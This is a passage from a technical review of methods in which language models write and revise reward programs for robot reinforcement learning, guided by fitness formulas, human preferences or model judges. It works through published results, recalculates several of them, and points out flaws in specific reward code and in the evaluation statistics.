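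The researchers also started the search from an expert's reward on several two-handed tasks. The resulting reward beat both the expert's and ordinary Eureka's every time, even where the expert's was poor. The researchers suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

### A known goal

Eureka's automatic version needs a fitness formula, such as forward speed for the Ant robot's running task. Someone must therefore specify the goal before Eureka can find a reward that helps a learner reach it. If one policy runs smoothly and another lurches along at the same speed, the formula gives them equal scores, so the search does not favour the smooth one.

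Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness formula may not match what people want, and in a separate experiment they replaced it with reflections written by a person. REvolve, the method of Hazra and colleagues, uses people's judgements instead of the formula.

### Newer search methods

More recent work has mostly tried to improve the search. Eureka builds each round on the best program from the previous round, so a bad round can lose earlier progress. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 address this or related weaknesses. In the experiments on RF-Agent, MLREF and R2E, a formula scored the behaviour, without human judges.

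Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the programs in a tree, where each new program branches off from the one it revises. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from board games, to decide which program to revise next. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N}} + \sigma(v)\right)$$

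$Q$ reflects the fitness of the program and its best descendants, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited it. The last term, $\sigma(v)$, is the language model's rescaled estimate of whether the reward would produce an expert policy. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search. Suppose one branch has a normalised $Q$ of 0.8 after ten visits and a second has 0.5 after one. Their parent has 20 visits, and the model's estimates for the two are equal. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the second branch scores higher, 1.73 to 1.19. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the first scores higher, 0.88 to 0.75.

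The model then revises the chosen program in one of five ways. It can change the structure, change the weights, borrow components from other high-scoring programs, reason from the history of edits along the branch, or write a program unlike the existing ones. In the normalised scores, 0 is the score from training directly on the fitness formula and 1 is the score of the expert's reward. On seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 candidates each, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 with GPT-4o, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63.

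*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) evolves a population of reward program structures and fits their numerical parameters in a separate step. On a range of robot control tasks, Li and colleagues report better and more efficient reward design than strong baselines, and better results than human-designed rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, say the fitting step uses preferences. They list *R\** among the automated successors to Eureka, so the preferences presumably do not come from people.

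Liu and colleagues' system keeps useful components from one round to the next in a pool, storing each with a name, a description and its code. In each round, the language model may add, delete, modify or rewrite components, and the reward is a weighted sum of those that the system selects. If every new version of the pool performs clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool. The weights combine the language model's suggestions with the correlation, during training, between each component's value and the policy's performance. This correlation can mislead, as in the example of the spoon behind the patient's head, because a component's value may rise with performance without contributing to it.

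Across 17 tasks, MLREF's average score was 25.2 per cent higher than the best rival's in the locomotion group and 6.6 per cent higher in the manipulation group. The paper's locomotion group also includes two robot hands and an arm that opens a cabinet. MLREF had the highest score on only six tasks, and some of its results varied widely between training runs. On one robot hand, it scored 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, while both rivals scored above 16.

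*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three sets of instructions. The "Explorer" proposes unusual rewards, the "Guardian" makes cautious repairs to the best one so far, and the "Evolver" combines two good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best programs from any round. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second round and none in the fifth, and the other two split the rest equally. On six Isaac Gym tasks, R2E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. Searching more candidates raised the score on the Ant task from 4.83 with 16 candidates to 7.26 with 80 and 7.68 with 112.

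Gao and colleagues include REvolve in their comparisons, as do Chang and colleagues, but both groups replace its human judges with the task's formula. Its lower scores there are therefore weak evidence of how well it works with people.

### How large the gains are

The averages depend heavily on the cabinet task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training on the expert's reward scored only 0.11 on this task, and training on the formula itself scored 0.04. A normalised score divides by the difference between these two, so every extra 0.07 counts as much as the expert's entire improvement over the formula. The last column below shows the averages recalculated from the published task scores without this task.

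| Study and language model | Method | All tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

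The newer methods still lead in the first two studies, but by smaller margins. Eureka leads in the third. RF-Agent keeps more of its lead with GPT-4o-mini, at 1.25 to 0.83.

Results on the two-handed tasks are no more consistent. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and allowed 512 candidates per task. In their tests, Eureka reached less than half of the experts' success rate on several tasks, including twisting off a bottle cap, while RF-Agent matched the experts or did slightly better on those tasks. When Liu and colleagues ran both methods with about 80 candidates and a newer model, Eureka succeeded 99 per cent of the time on the bottle cap. It averaged 0.66 over the ten tasks, and RF-Agent averaged 0.65.

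The choice of language model may matter more than the choice of search method. Liu and colleagues tested variants of MLREF on three tasks. Without the pool of components, the method's central idea, MLREF retained 73 per cent of its full performance on average. It retained 41 per cent when they kept the pool but replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o.

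## Guiding the search with human judgements

REvolve keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but replaces the fitness formula with human evaluators. It selects reward programs based on which videos the evaluators prefer, and GPT-4 uses their comments to revise the programs.

### A population of reward programs

Hazra and colleagues took their search from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and make new ones by altering and combining the better ones. In REvolve each candidate is a reward program, and each round of the search is a *generation*:

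1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the variables that the environment makes available and advice on format. It writes 16 reward programs, which the search spreads over 13 *sub-populations*.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each program.
3. Evaluators watch videos of the policies in pairs, each 30 to 40 seconds long. They pick the better one or declare a tie, and tick aspects of the behaviour that were good or bad.
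4. The Elo rule turns the choices into a rating for each policy, which becomes the fitness of the program that trained it.
5. A new program stays in its sub-population only if it raises the average fitness there.
6. The search picks parents from the surviving programs, favouring those with high fitness, and GPT-4 writes the next 16 programs from them.

In a *mutation*, GPT-4 changes one component of one parent program. The prompt contains that program, the evaluators' comments, and the highest, lowest and average value of each component at intervals during training. GPT-4 has to choose a component, explain the change and then write the code. The prompt also includes a suggestion to rescale, rewrite or drop any component whose value hardly moved during training.

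In a *crossover*, GPT-4 combines components from two parent programs. If one has a good speed term and the other a good lane term, the new program can have both. Classic evolutionary algorithms splice candidates at random, which would break most programs, but GPT-4 can read both parents and write a program that runs.

The sub-populations evolve separately, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. Programs occasionally migrate from one sub-population to another, which lets a useful component spread. Eureka builds each round on a single program, so it lacks this protection.

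The rule in step 5 works only if the evaluators compare new policies with old ones. A comparison moves Elo points from one policy to the other, so if the 16 new policies were compared only with each other, their average rating would stay at 1500 however good they were. Survivors of earlier generations tend to have ratings above 1500, so a better generation could look worse than the one before.

Thirteen sub-populations are also a lot for 16 programs. If each receives at least one program, at least ten of them start with exactly one. A sub-population of one has no second parent for a crossover, and its average fitness is the rating of its only member. A new program then has to beat that one rating, which may be off by more than 100 points with about 25 comparisons per policy. Over the six later generations, each sub-population gets only about seven new programs on average, which leaves little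 time for separate lineages to develop.

### Evaluators and computing time

Over seven generations, the ten evaluators' 1,400 judgements covered $7 \times 16 = 112$ reward programs.

The driving search used 5,600 processor-hours on 16 A100s, a type of graphics processor for data centres, which is four processor-hours per judgement. A generation took 50 hours for driving, but 24 hours for the other two tasks, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. A full search of seven generations for one of these tasks comes to $7 \times 24 \times 16 = 2{,}688$ processor-hours on the same 16 processors.

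For driving, the evaluators spend roughly 12 to 16 hours in total watching, while training alone takes $7 \times 50 = 350$ hours. They therefore have to come back about every two days for more than two weeks. A designer who wanted more reliable ratings could ask for more comparisons of existing policies, which would add little time. Trying more rewards would add much more, because it requires training new policies.

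### How a comment changes the code

Hazra and colleagues print one mutation in full. Evaluators had ticked collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed and the handling of junctions and turns as good, and smooth steering as bad. The parent program already had a bonus for smooth steering, based on the standard deviation $s$ of recent steering actions. With the program's temperature parameter set to 1, GPT-4 changed the bonus from

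$$e^{-s/0.1} \quad\text{to}\quad e^{-s^2/0.01}$$

| Steering deviation $s$ | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The weaving car from the hand-written reward swung its wheel 8 degrees each way at every step, which is a deviation of 0.2 in the simulator's steering units. Swings of 2 degrees give a deviation of 0.05. The new bonus is therefore more lenient towards small corrections and harsher towards wide swings. This is the stated aim in GPT-4's explanation, since a driver needs to make minor corrections.

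The evaluators only identified steering as the problem. GPT-4 added the idea that small corrections are harmless, and the threshold of 0.1 was already in the parent program. An evaluator who disliked constant small twitches would have ticked the same box, and this edit would have made the reward worse by her standard. Evaluators' comments can therefore identify which component to change, but it takes the next round of votes to show whether the change was right.

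According to the explanation, the revised reward also has a "sharper gradient", meaning that a small improvement in steering raises the reward by more than before. This holds for deviations between about 0.04 and 0.17. For the car that weaves at 0.2, however, an improvement to 0.19 used to raise the bonus by 0.014 and now raises it by 0.009, so the cars with the worst steering gain less from a slight improvement than they did before.

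Neither version fully captures what people mean by smooth. A standard deviation ignores the order of the steering actions, so left, left, right, right, which could be part of an ordinary lane change, scores the same as left, right, left, right, which is a wobble. To penalise only the wobble, the program would have to measure the change from each action to the next, and GPT-4 doesn't get that information from a tick next to "smooth steering".

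### Human and automatic feedback

To find out what people contribute, Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve Auto, a version that replaces the votes with a hand-written fitness formula and leaves comments out of the prompts. The best driving reward from the human-guided search scored 0.84 on this formula, compared with 0.81 for the best from REvolve Auto and 0.653 for the best hand-tuned expert weights.

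The human-guided search surprisingly did better than REvolve Auto, even though REvolve Auto selected for the formula directly. The comments may explain this, since "smooth steering was bad" gives GPT-4 more specific information than a low score does. But the two versions differ in both votes and comments, so the result doesn't show whether the votes or the comments helped. A search with comments but formula-based selection would separate their effects.

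The gap may also be due to chance, because the experiments used only two random seeds. If two runs scored 0.80 and 0.82, their average would be 0.81, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.13 either way, assuming normally distributed scores. A lead of 0.03 is well within that range. REvolve Auto in turn scored higher than Eureka, which is better evidence for the evolutionary search as a whole because both used a formula to do the judging.

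The main plot of the driving results has a different weakness, which is that it shows scores on the hand-written formula, and that formula ignores steering smoothness. A high score therefore doesn't establish that people would enjoy the ride, which was the reason for involving them. Hazra and colleagues address this by having new people evaluate the results. These evaluators ranked the methods in the same order as the formula did: REvolve, REvolve Auto, Eureka and the expert's reward. This makes it unlikely that the search had only adapted to the tastes of its own ten judges. New evaluators can't make up for the small number of training runs, though, because they can judge only the policies those runs produced.

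People also had less to teach GPT-4 through their judgements than the set-up suggests, because the driving prompt already includes the target speed. The winning rewards from both versions of REvolve centre on 9 to 10.5 metres per second, the same range as the expert's reward. Speed accounts for half of the fitness formula, so GPT-4 had a large part of the answer before anyone watched a video.

### The winning driving reward

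The reward that scored 0.84 is short enough to check by hand. If the car hits something or drops below 4.5 metres per second, it receives −1. Otherwise the program adds three terms:

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{-u/0.5}} \;+\; e^{-d/0.1} \;+\; 0.5\,e^{-s/0.1}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the centre of the road and $s$ is again the steering deviation. The speed score $u$ is $1 - |v - 9.75|/1.75$ when the speed $v$ is inside the target range and −1 when outside. The last line of the program limits the total to between −1 and 1.

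Because of that limit, position and steering affect the reward only when the car's speed is outside the target range. Inside the range, the speed term alone is between 1.52 and 1.76, so the total is always above 1 and the program reduces it to 1. A car that weaves well off centre at 10 metres per second gets the same reward as one that keeps perfectly straight. At 8 metres per second, which is outside the range, a car half a metre off centre gets 0.75 for steady steering and 0.31 for weaving with a deviation of 0.2.

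The winning reward function from REvolve Auto has a similar flaw. One of its bonuses reaches 1 whenever the forward distance reading is 20 or more, and its other bonuses are never negative. On an open road, it therefore gives the full reward at any speed above 4.5 metres per second.

The policy trained on the winning reward program from the human-guided search still drove well as measured by the formula, perhaps because a car that strays from its lane eventually hits something and receives a reward of −1. The evaluators selected for good driving and had no reason to care how the code produced it. But a designer who reused this program in another simulator for its smoothness term would get no smoothness from it at the target speed. She could find the fault with a few minutes of arithmetic, which would be impossible with a neural reward model, but only if she checked the terms instead of trusting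 their names.

### ICPL: showing the model a good and a bad example

REvolve needs a group of evaluators and a rating system. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, manage with one person and no ratings. (They are not the group behind the template method.) The name stands for in-context preference learning. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. Each round goes as follows:

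1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's code, and writes six reward programs. The system asks for replacements until all six run.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each program, and the system makes a video of each policy.
3. The person picks the best video and the worst.
4. The next prompt contains the program behind the best video, labelled as the good example, and the program behind the worst, labelled as the bad one. It also gives the values that each program's components took during training.

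GPT-4's prompt includes an instruction to build on the good example and not on the bad one. It also includes a history of the search, which consists of the component values of every earlier good example and another language model's description of how each good example differs from the one before. After five rounds, the person chooses a final winner from the five best videos.

REvolve gives GPT-4 people's comments on which aspect of the behaviour was wrong. ICPL gives it no reasons, so GPT-4 has to infer what the person liked from two programs and their labels. This avoids mistaken reasons from people, but GPT-4 may attribute the person's choice to the wrong difference between the programs.

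To compare the human effort with that of other methods, Yu and colleagues convert these choices into pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45, and the final choice among five winners takes another four:

$$5 \times (5 + 4) + 4 = 49$$

The person makes 11 choices. A round has $6 \times 5 = 30$ possible outcomes, so it provides at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of information, and the whole session provides at most about 27. That is very little for specifying a program with several formulas and a dozen constants, so most of the program has to come from GPT-4's training.

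### Where the savings come from

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues used simulated preferences on the nine Isaac Gym tasks. They used each task's formula to pick the best and worst policy in each round, but never gave GPT-4 the formula or its scores. They compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward model from comparisons: PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. All the methods reached the same score on the two easiest tasks. The table covers five of the other seven and gives only the best of the three learned models' scores for each task. The fourth column shows the best of 30 programs that GPT-4 wrote without any feedback.

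| Task | Learned model, 49 comparisons | Learned model, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow Hand turning an object | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro Hand turning an object | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

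Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL cuts human effort at least thirtyfold. On the seven harder tasks, the learned models performed worse than ICPL even when they were given 1,500 comparisons, about 31 times as many as ICPL used, or 15,000.

Most of this saving comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge. On all seven tasks, its best program without feedback beat every learned model trained on 15,000 comparisons. A person would still need 29 comparisons to pick that program out of 30. Preferences then raised the score by 40 per cent for the Shadow Hand and 29 per cent for Ant, but by only 11 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the Allegro Hand.

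The comparison also favours ICPL in other ways. GPT-4 reads the environment's code, while a learned reward model starts with no knowledge of the task. Every reported score is the best of five experiments, but each ICPL experiment trains 30 policies and keeps the one that scores best on the true formula, while a learned-model experiment trains only one. The learned models also had to learn from whole runs, because episodes in these tasks vary in length. Whole runs give a network much less precise information about which moments were good than the two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

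ICPL did about as well as a version of Eureka restricted to six programs per round, scoring 12.04 to Eureka's 10.86 on Ant and 25.03 to its 25.25 on the Allegro Hand. Eureka also passes the numerical scores to GPT-4, so labelling the best and worst programs seems to help nearly as much as providing scores. But with simulated preferences, the same formula selects the winner in both methods.

The rejected example may contribute little. When Yu and colleagues removed both it and the search history, the scores on Ant (11.97) and the Shadow Hand (13.66) were about the same as before. The cabinet score fell from 1.00 to 0.51 and the humanoid score from 9.23 to 8.21. Results varied so much between experiments that the humanoid difference may be due to chance.

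### Real people as judges

Yu and colleagues then replaced the formula with volunteers who had no experience of the tasks. Five of them worked on the Isaac Gym tasks, one task each, and ran five experiments. Each experiment took two to three days, mostly because the volunteers waited several hours for each round of training. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random speed commands, because nobody could tell from a video whether the dog was following them.

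With a human judge, the best scores were 11.14 on Ant and 10.74 on the Shadow Hand, both between the score without feedback and the score with simulated preferences. The best humanoid score was 8.39, almost the same as without feedback. The human trials used the newer GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback match those from the simulated experiments, which used GPT-4, so part of the improvement may be due to the newer model.

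One volunteer's choices show how a search can recover from a mistaken choice. In the first round of the running task, the six humanoids had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer immediately ruled out the two weakest because they were mostly spinning, then picked the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94, because the two ran in slightly different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. Over five rounds the chosen policies scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The score could drop in the fourth round because ICPL has no rule for keeping the best policy so far, and builds on each round's winner even if an earlier one was better.

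The chosen programs also contain a mistake that the volunteer could not have seen by comparing videos, because it made no visible difference to the running. The programs subtract "penalties" for force, unnatural joint angles and large actions, each of the form $e^{-x/T}$. This expression is largest when $x$ is zero, so the programs penalise a relaxed robot more than a straining one. GPT-4 kept adjusting $T$ to make the terms more effective but never corrected the sign. In the last program, each penalty subtracts at most 0.02 per step, while running at 5 metres per second adds about 93.

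### A humanoid that jumps

Two volunteers worked on the task closest to a tacit judgement, which was to make a humanoid jump "like a real human". Most candidate policies lifted one leg, pushed off with the other and lowered the first leg to stay in the air longer. This counts as a jump by any simple measure of height, and the researchers report that the reward functions that produced it improved little in later rounds.

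In the trial they describe, the volunteer rejected this movement in the first round and chose a humanoid that appeared to be attempting a jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the policy bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off. A formula for height would have discarded the first winner, but the volunteer could see that its movement was more promising. Six rounds correspond to $6 \times 9 + 5 = 59$ comparisons.

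Yu and colleagues showed 20 other people this jump and the best one that GPT-4's programs had produced without feedback, in random order. Seventeen preferred the jump from ICPL. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 times. But all 20 compared the same two videos, so the vote shows that one jump looks better than the other but is little evidence of how often ICPL would produce a good one.

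The volunteer's preference for a two-legged jump shaped which constants survived, but it is not stated in the published code. The reward has four terms: rising, not moving sideways, low contact force under the feet, and the position of the leg joints. The revisions kept all four terms and mostly changed their scales. The force term adds up the force on both legs and the joint term averages over them, so no term rewards the legs for moving together. A comment in the code describes the joint term as encouraging movement away from the neutral position, but the term is highest at neutral.

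## Models in place of human judges

Each round of a reward search produces new policies, so people have to keep coming back over days or weeks to judge them. A *model judge*, a language or vision-language model that evaluates rollouts in place of a person, can provide judgements while training is still running, and it is cheap. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a full training run at about $2.50 to $3 with judgements from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and at $40 to $50 with the larger GPT-4o.

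### From similarity scores to preferences

The simplest automatic judge never answers a question. OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on captioned pictures, so that it turns a picture and a matching sentence into similar lists of numbers. The reward for a camera image $o_t$ is then the cosine of the angle between its list, $F_I(o_t)$, and the list for the task description $l$:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(l)\|\,\|F_I(o_t)\|}$$

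*Preference VLM* (2025) describes this reward as often too coarse for manipulation. The reward only roughly tracks task progress during an expert's run. It also scores one image at a time, and a single image cannot show whether a movement is smooth.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, use a vision-language model to make comparisons instead. Their system picks two images at random from the policy's experience, and the model describes how well each one meets the stated goal. Given this analysis in a second prompt, the model then labels the pair, choosing the first image, the second, or no discernible difference. The system drops the undecided pairs and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used. It repeats the process as the policy improves.

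On six of seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons from the benchmark's own reward. Policies trained on CLIP similarity solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. On every task, asking the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 gave worse results than asking it for comparisons. In the drawer task it probably scored most images 0, and the reward model learned to output 0 everywhere.

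These comparisons are almost entirely about what the robot achieved rather than how it moved. For the three tasks with a simulated arm, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent to focus the model on the object. Because the model couldn't see the arm, it had no way to prefer a skilful grasp to a clumsy one.

### Judging from numbers

Jian and colleagues considered GPT-4o too weak at fine detail in video, too slow and too expensive, so they used a language model to compare numerical logs instead. For a walking robot, the log lists the commanded speed, the body's velocity, height and tilt, and which feet touch the ground. The prompt describes the task and the desired style, such as a bounding gait, and suggests some criteria. The model receives five pairs of logs at a time and picks the better log in each pair.

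A reward model learns from these labels during training and assumes that 15 per cent of them are random, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed 10 per cent for people. For tasks that depend on rhythm, it takes the last eight time steps as input, since the foot contacts at one moment don't show how fast the robot is stepping. The system retrains the reward model only on recent rollouts, because the useful distinction early on is between standing up and lying down, while later the gait matters more. The policy trains on the sum of the learned reward and a hand-written one.

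A simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, took 2.78 steps per second with the hand-written reward alone. With the learned reward added, it took 4.54 when prompted for quick steps and 1.67 when prompted for slow ones. With Eureka's rewards, the rate changed only to 3.06 and 2.38 respectively. The robot also learned a full backflip with the learned reward, whereas it rotated about 49 degrees on average with the hand-written reward and 53 with Eureka's. All three methods had the same help, including practising jumps first, starting some attempts in mid-air and training at reduced weight.

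Step rate and bounding show up in foot contacts, so this kind of judge can assess them. But a person still chose which variables to log, and a mannerism that leaves no trace in those variables can't affect the judgement, even if anyone would notice it on video. A reward program has the same limit.

### ROOT: written critiques of videos

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, have a model watch each policy and describe what is wrong with its movement. Other models use the description to revise the reward code, so the result is still a program that people can read. The stated aim is to find a reward $r$ with a small *behavioural gap*:

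$$\Delta_H(r; T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d_H(\tau, T)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of the policy trained on $r$, $T$ is the task in words, and $d_H$ is how far the rollout falls short of what the user had in mind. This is the reward design problem with $-d_H$ as the fitness. Nobody can compute $d_H$, so the search relies on the critiques:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes several first reward programs, each from different design hints.
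2. The system trains a new policy on each program and films it from several angles.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the videos with the task and describes the remaining faults.
4. Everything goes into an *experience tree*. Each node holds a program, its policy, the plan behind the latest change, the training statistics, the critique and a short lesson. Failed attempts stay in the tree.
5. A language model in the role of *Proposer* studies the tree and suggests which program to revise and how. A *Critic* has to name at least one overlooked attempt and one weakness in the suggestion. After some rounds of debate, a *Strategist* chooses the program and writes exact instructions for the next version.
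6. When the budget runs out, the system returns the policy whose written description best fits the task.

Gao and colleagues' RF-Agent also keeps its programs in a tree, but it chooses the next one with a formula based on fitness scores, whereas ROOT's choice depends on the models' reading of the record. To allow for mistakes in that record, the Proposer's prompt gives measured speed or survival precedence over any video description that conflicts with it.

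The seven simulated tasks used four robots. Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah had to move forward as fast as possible. The four-legged Ant had to crawl sideways like a crab and creep like a spider. The Go2 had to trot (diagonal legs together), pace (legs on the same side together) and canter (a three-beat gait). The researchers compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward, LAPP, the template method of Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, and CARD, another method in which a language model revises reward code. They ran LAPP without its hand-written reward, so its results here are weak evidence of how the published version would perform.

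Three vision-language models that were not used in the search rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the strongest baseline, the template method, averaged 3.56. Much of this gap reflects ROOT's consistency across tasks. It scored highest outright on only two, the crab-crawl and the canter. It tied for the top score with at least one baseline on four others, and scored slightly below Eureka on the pace.

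People compared videos for three of the tasks and preferred ROOT in 51 to 63 per cent of choices, excluding ties. It would take about 60 independent judgements to clearly distinguish a 63 per cent preference from chance, and almost 10,000 for a 51 per cent preference.

To see what the tree and the videos contribute, the researchers repeated the search on the same three tasks without them. The accuracy figures come from simulator measurements of the gait.

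| Version of ROOT | Mean mark | Mean gait accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| Without history | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| Without history or video critiques | 1.84 | 1.9% |

The history clearly matters a great deal. The critiques helped when there was no history, mostly on the canter, where removing them cut accuracy from 19.6 to 1.4 per cent. No version dropped only the critiques, so their contribution to the full method is unknown. The reported spread comes from repeated rollouts of one chosen policy, not repeated searches, so luck in the search may account for some of the differences.

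Sadikoglu and colleagues then ran the trotting policy on a physical Go2 robot without further training. In seven or eight trials per controller, the policy stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. In a trot, diagonal feet land at the same time, and the manufacturer's controller came closer to this on average.

### Checking ROOT's judges

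The results include both the panel's marks and the gait accuracy for five of the tasks. Each cell below gives the mark out of 5, then the accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trot | Pace | Canter | Crab-crawl | Spider-creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 4.67 / 79.6 | 4.56 / 74.9 | 2.78 / 0.8 | 2.56 / 1.8 | 2.06 / 1.0 |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 / 78.1 | 4.39 / 77.5 | 2.72 / 67.8 | 2.72 / 65.2 | 3.56 / 15.9 |
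| Template method | 4.61 / 9.8 | 4.39 / 13.7 | 2.22 / 1.4 | 3.67 / 32.3 | 3.56 / 35.0 |
| CARD | 4.67 / 79.5 | 4.50 / 76.1 | 3.50 / 19.1 | 2.56 / 1.4 | 1.17 / 12.6 |
| LAPP | 3.94 / 0.0 | 4.17 / 7.5 | 3.22 / 70.8 | 3.39 / 31.2 | 3.89 / 54.4 |
| ROOT | 4.67 / 86.8 | 4.50 / 78.4 | 3.61 / 70.5 | 4.44 / 47.7 | 3.89 / 35.5 |

The panel gave LAPP's trotting policy a score of 3.94 although its accuracy was zero, and gave the pacing policy 4.17 although its accuracy was about 7 per cent. The template method's trot scored 4.61 with an accuracy under 10 per cent. High scores for the trot and the pace helped make the template method the "strongest baseline", so the main comparison of 4.14 with 3.56 depends partly on scores that conflict with the measured accuracy.

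The accuracy figure also has faults. For the trot and the pace, it is the product of four scores between 0 and 1, for survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness. Four scores of 0.95 give 81 per cent, but a single zero makes the total zero. LAPP's trotting policy may therefore have scored zero for speed while moving its legs in roughly the right order. The panel marked posture and coordination, so its marks may be less wrong than they appear. The policy still failed the task, which required steady forward movement.

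For Ant's spider-creep, the accuracy measures foot contacts while the robot moves forward, but not whether it keeps its body close to the ground, which the instruction also required. People preferred ROOT to the pooled baselines on both Ant tasks, although Text2Reward's policy was more accurate on the crab-crawl and LAPP's on the spider-creep. Sadikoglu and colleagues infer that contact patterns don't capture everything people notice. That is plausible, but pooling the baselines weakens the evidence. If ROOT won 80 per cent of comparisons with three weak baselines and 30 per cent with two strong ones, it would win 60 per cent overall despite usually losing to the strong ones.

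The panel is much better at ranking policies than at grading them. The table contains 75 pairs of policies for the same task, and the panel gave the two policies different marks in 67 of those pairs. The more accurate policy got the higher mark in 53 of the 67 (79 per cent). Many of these pairs were easy to tell apart, and the judges also received simulator data on falls. Even so, a search that only has to choose between candidates could make some use of this panel, but a designer who wanted to know whether a robot was trotting could not rely on a mark of 4.

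### Agreement with people

Human raters often disagree with each other. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two raters assessed model-generated videos of robots. They gave exactly the same answer in 53.6 per cent of 8,093 judgements of physical realism, and in 56 per cent of 300 judgements of whether different camera views matched. Exact agreement counts even slightly different ratings as disagreement, but these figures still show that one person's ratings are an unreliable standard for testing a model judge. A model judge should be compared with several people, and its agreement with them should be measured against how well they agree with each other.

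Models tend to judge pairs of videos more accurately when the videos differ more. In *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 compared videos of a robot by estimating its body tilt and height, and only about 60 per cent of its preference labels were correct. Choosing pairs that were easier to tell apart raised this accuracy by roughly 20 per cent. *PRIMT* (2025) checked labels against those of human experts and found that models judging images were generally more accurate when the two rollouts looked more different. Models that read only text descriptions sometimes missed contacts and alignment. This is a problem for a reward search, because its candidates become more alike as they improve, so the judge is least reliable when the remaining differences are matters of style.

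Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, tested this kind of judgement on human movement, including fitness exercises, figure skating and diving. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes ROOT's critiques, did only slightly better than chance, as did two families of open models. Adding skeleton data or worked examples helped only in isolated cases, and turning the tasks into comparisons helped very little. The result casts doubt on whether such a model can recognise a graceful walk, although the models judged people rather than robots, and ROOT's gaits differ more visibly than two competent dives do.

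Coarser tests give more favourable results. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), people rated generated videos of four-legged robots for naturalness and two other qualities. On every quality, their average ratings put three video generators in the same order as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Each person rated the same 20 sets of three videos, which gave 400 scored sets in total. However, the ratings give only one ordering of the three generators per quality, and a random ordering would match one time in six. Agreement on averages also doesn't show that the model would choose the same video as a person when comparing two.

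Some aspects of good behaviour may not be visible in a video. *HumanTracker* (2026) compares humanoid robots that follow the same reference movement, using a score that combines pose, contact, force and velocity. Even the best judge can learn little about force from a video.

### Making scores respect preferences

Model judges also contradict themselves. A model may give one rollout 4 out of 5 and another 3, then prefer the second when it sees them together. A reward model trained on both kinds of label receives conflicting instructions. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, found such reversals in 20.15 per cent of the labelled pairs in their training data, which came from GPT-5-mini. (They are not the RL-VLM-F group.)

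Their method keeps the preferences and edits the scores. It lines up the rollouts of a task from worst to best according to the preferences, then looks for new scores $s'_i$ that never fall along the line and stay as close as possible to the old scores $s_i$:

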